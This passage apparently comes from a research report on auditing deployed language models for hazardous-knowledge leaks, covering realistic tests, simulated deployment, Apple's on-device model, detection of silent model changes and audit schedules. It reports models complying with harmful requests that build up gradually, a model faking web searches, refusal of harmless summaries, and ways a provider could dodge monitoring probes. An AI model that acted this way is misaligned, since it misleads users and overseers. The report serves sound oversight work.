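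More realistic tests also produced different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was stated openly, but often complied when the same harm was part of routine work or built up gradually. This supports including long, gradual conversations in the hazard domain. However, the requests changed along with their realism, so the difference doesn't show that Sonnet had been hiding anything. GPT-5.5 behaved less badly in the realistic tests, largely because they no longer contained the situations that had provoked drastic action.

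Critique refinement can move a message away from the subject a test is meant to cover. On GPT-5.5, a score for staying on the intended subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73 after revision. A hazard question that drifted this way might no longer belong to the hazard domain, so the auditor would have to check the revised questions and finalize the list before the audit. The critic is also a copy of the audited model, so an outside auditor would be sending draft questions to the provider. Using another company's model as the critic would avoid this, but the criticism would fit the audited model less well.

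### Conversations from real users

Starting from real conversations avoids much of the problem. In a method they call simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. All three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in ordinary traffic.

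The researchers used simulated deployment to predict how often a model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at data from its actual use, and they repeated the exercise on earlier releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of prompts on which earlier models had failed.

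The predicted rates were less reliable. One behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but occurred 35.2 times. For GPT-5.4, the method also did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

An outsider can try this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had each of three models continue 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat error is surprisingly small for such old conversations, but nobody has shown that this result holds for other companies' models.

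Ordinary traffic can't replace a designed sample, because so few people ask about hazardous subjects. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a question from the hazard domain. This figure is invented, but the true share is probably small. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten such questions. If all ten answers were clean, the 95 percent upper bound on the model's leak rate in the hazard domain would be 26 percent. Collecting the 628 questions that the (628, 2) plan requires would take more than six million conversations.

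The traffic would probably also miss people looking for dangerous information, who matter most here. They have good reason to choose a chat that leaves no record, and OpenAI's sample left out temporary chats, as well as business accounts and users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures are hard to detect. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. A hazard audit takes this approach to its limit by sampling only hazard questions. If hazard questions made up the invented share of conversations given above, a leak rate of 1 percent on them would mean one leak per million conversations overall.

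Real conversations could still improve the designed sample. The auditor could randomly draw the opening of a public conversation, such as one about ordinary biology, and add a randomly drawn hazard question as the user's next message. If the hazard domain includes questions asked this way, the binomial calculation applies unchanged. The opening would remove some signs of a test, but a sudden change of subject might also reveal the test, so the auditor should first compare how often the model recognizes that it is being tested with and without the openings.

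### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, used only queries to audit a deployed product, the language model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the customer's device. The audit covered reliability, not hazardous knowledge, but its design is close to what our auditor needs. They put fixed lists of questions to Apple's model and three similar small models, and they report sample sizes and intervals for their main results.

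One list had 110 questions with false premises, such as asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently invented an answer to 69 percent of them (95 percent interval, 60 to 77 percent). It could tell when to answer, wrongly declining only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable control questions. It also refused 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other three models refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for one of 304 items.

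A refusal from this model would be very weak evidence about its knowledge, since it refused nearly a fifth of a set of harmless requests. The samples are also only large enough to detect common failures reliably. A sample of 110 questions is plenty for estimating a rate near 69 percent, but a model that leaked 1 percent of the time would leak on none of the 110 questions in a third of audits.

The researchers also trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones by 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. It did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. A person who doesn't know the subject therefore can't recognise a correct answer by its style, which makes a single leak less useful. Comparing several answers to the same question worked much better. When the researchers kept only the answers on which five tries agreed, accuracy on factual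 questions rose from 43 to 83 percent, but only 28 percent of the questions still had an answer. A misuse scenario should therefore assume that a patient user can sort good answers from bad at least some of the time.

When the model runs on the auditor's own laptop, the answers don't pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can't pick out the auditor's account and route it to a safer model. But Pandey and colleagues didn't record which build of the model or which version of the operating system they tested. If Apple changed the model in an update, nobody could tell whether the published rates described the old version or the new one.

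### How often served models change

A model behind an online interface can change without the customer updating anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes. Some services return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers. The numbers vary a little between requests even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over two groups of requests. In laboratory tests on small models, it could detect a change as small as one step of further training.

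In one study, researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 service-years, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weights models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI services showed no changes in 6.9 service-years, but by the rule of three that is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 a year. The two providers that replied to questions about suspected changes declined to give details.

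Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore devised a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest reply. Let Δ be the difference between the model's raw scores for tokens A and B, and let T be the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Then

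P(A) / P(B) = e^(Δ/T)

In an exact tie, Δ is zero and both tokens are equally likely at any temperature. If a small change to the model moves Δ to 0.01, the ratio of token A's probability to token B's becomes 1.01 at the usual temperature of 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model almost never samples token B.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced different replies. They recorded 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, then sent each input three times in every later check. The table compares the number of queries this method uses with the number used by *Model Equality Testing*, an older method that compares two sets of longer answers.

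| Method | What the service must return | Queries to set up | Queries per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 | 10 |
| Border inputs | Text | Under 1,500 on most services to find inputs, then 250 | 15 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | 250 |

The figures for log-probability tracking and model equality testing come from the laboratory comparison. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) starts from a trusted sample of the model's answers, which an auditor could collect on the day of certification. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares one answer per prompt with about 100 from a local copy of the model, so only auditors who have the weights can use it.

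In a 23-day trial on 53 services, border inputs revealed lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year across the trial, nearly three times the earlier rate. Both rates are very uncertain, and the trial covered cheap services, so neither is a reliable estimate for a leading company's main product.

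If changes arrived at random at 0.86 a year, a certificate would have a 42 percent chance of still describing the served model after twelve months. At 2.4 a year, the chance would be 55 percent after three months.

### A rule for repeating the audit

An auditor can use these methods to decide when to test again, but not to determine whether the model has become more dangerous. New hardware or an altered system prompt may trigger an alarm. A provider could also evade the checks by recognising the monitoring queries and answering those consistently. A more serious problem for a hazard audit is that the checks can miss important changes. If the provider switched off a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the model's reply to a monitoring query such as the letter "x" would stay the same.

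The auditor also needs to control false alarms. Suppose each of the five border inputs has two equally likely replies. Three tries at one input will all give the same reply with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent, even if nothing has changed. This will happen at all five inputs with probability 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If the auditor checks once a day and raises an alarm whenever it happens at all five, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 30 percent. Requiring the same result on two days in a row lowers the yearly chance to about 1 in 3,000. Both rules will miss changes that break the tie between replies at only some of the inputs.

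A workable rule would have four parts:

1. Record the reference replies immediately before the audit, and check them again immediately after it. If they differ, the audit covered more than one model and has to start again.
2. Check the service daily from ordinary accounts for as long as the certificate is in force.
3. Suspend the certificate after two alarms in a row or an announced change, and run the full sampling plan again with newly drawn questions.
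4. Repeat the full plan every three months in any case, because the daily checks can't detect a change that affects only hazard questions.

The daily checks cost almost nothing, since even hourly checks came to about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Four full audits under (628, 2) take 2,512 questions, which is within the auditor's budget of 3,000.

The error risks apply to each audit, so the chance of at least one error grows over a year of audits. A model that stays at the acceptable leak rate would fail at least one of four audits about 10 percent of the time. If a provider released four versions in a year, all at the rejectable rate, at least one would pass 19 percent of the time. Answers from an earlier version can't reduce either risk, because they came from a different model.

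### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It doesn't set a sample size or a permitted error rate. Ulurmak and Kurban found that developers use different threat models, numbers of attempts and graders, so a regulator couldn't take either figure from common practice.

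Kaur's reporting template would be a better starting point for a rule. For each category of harm, it requires the number of trials and harmful outcomes, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between related answers, and upper bounds with and without an adjustment for that correlation. It also requires the procedure's success rates against a model known to have the capability and against an acceptable one. If a harm is too rare for clean results to certify its absence, the developer must say so and name the other evidence it relies on. The template has no fields for the exact model version served or the dates of testing, which a regulator should add.
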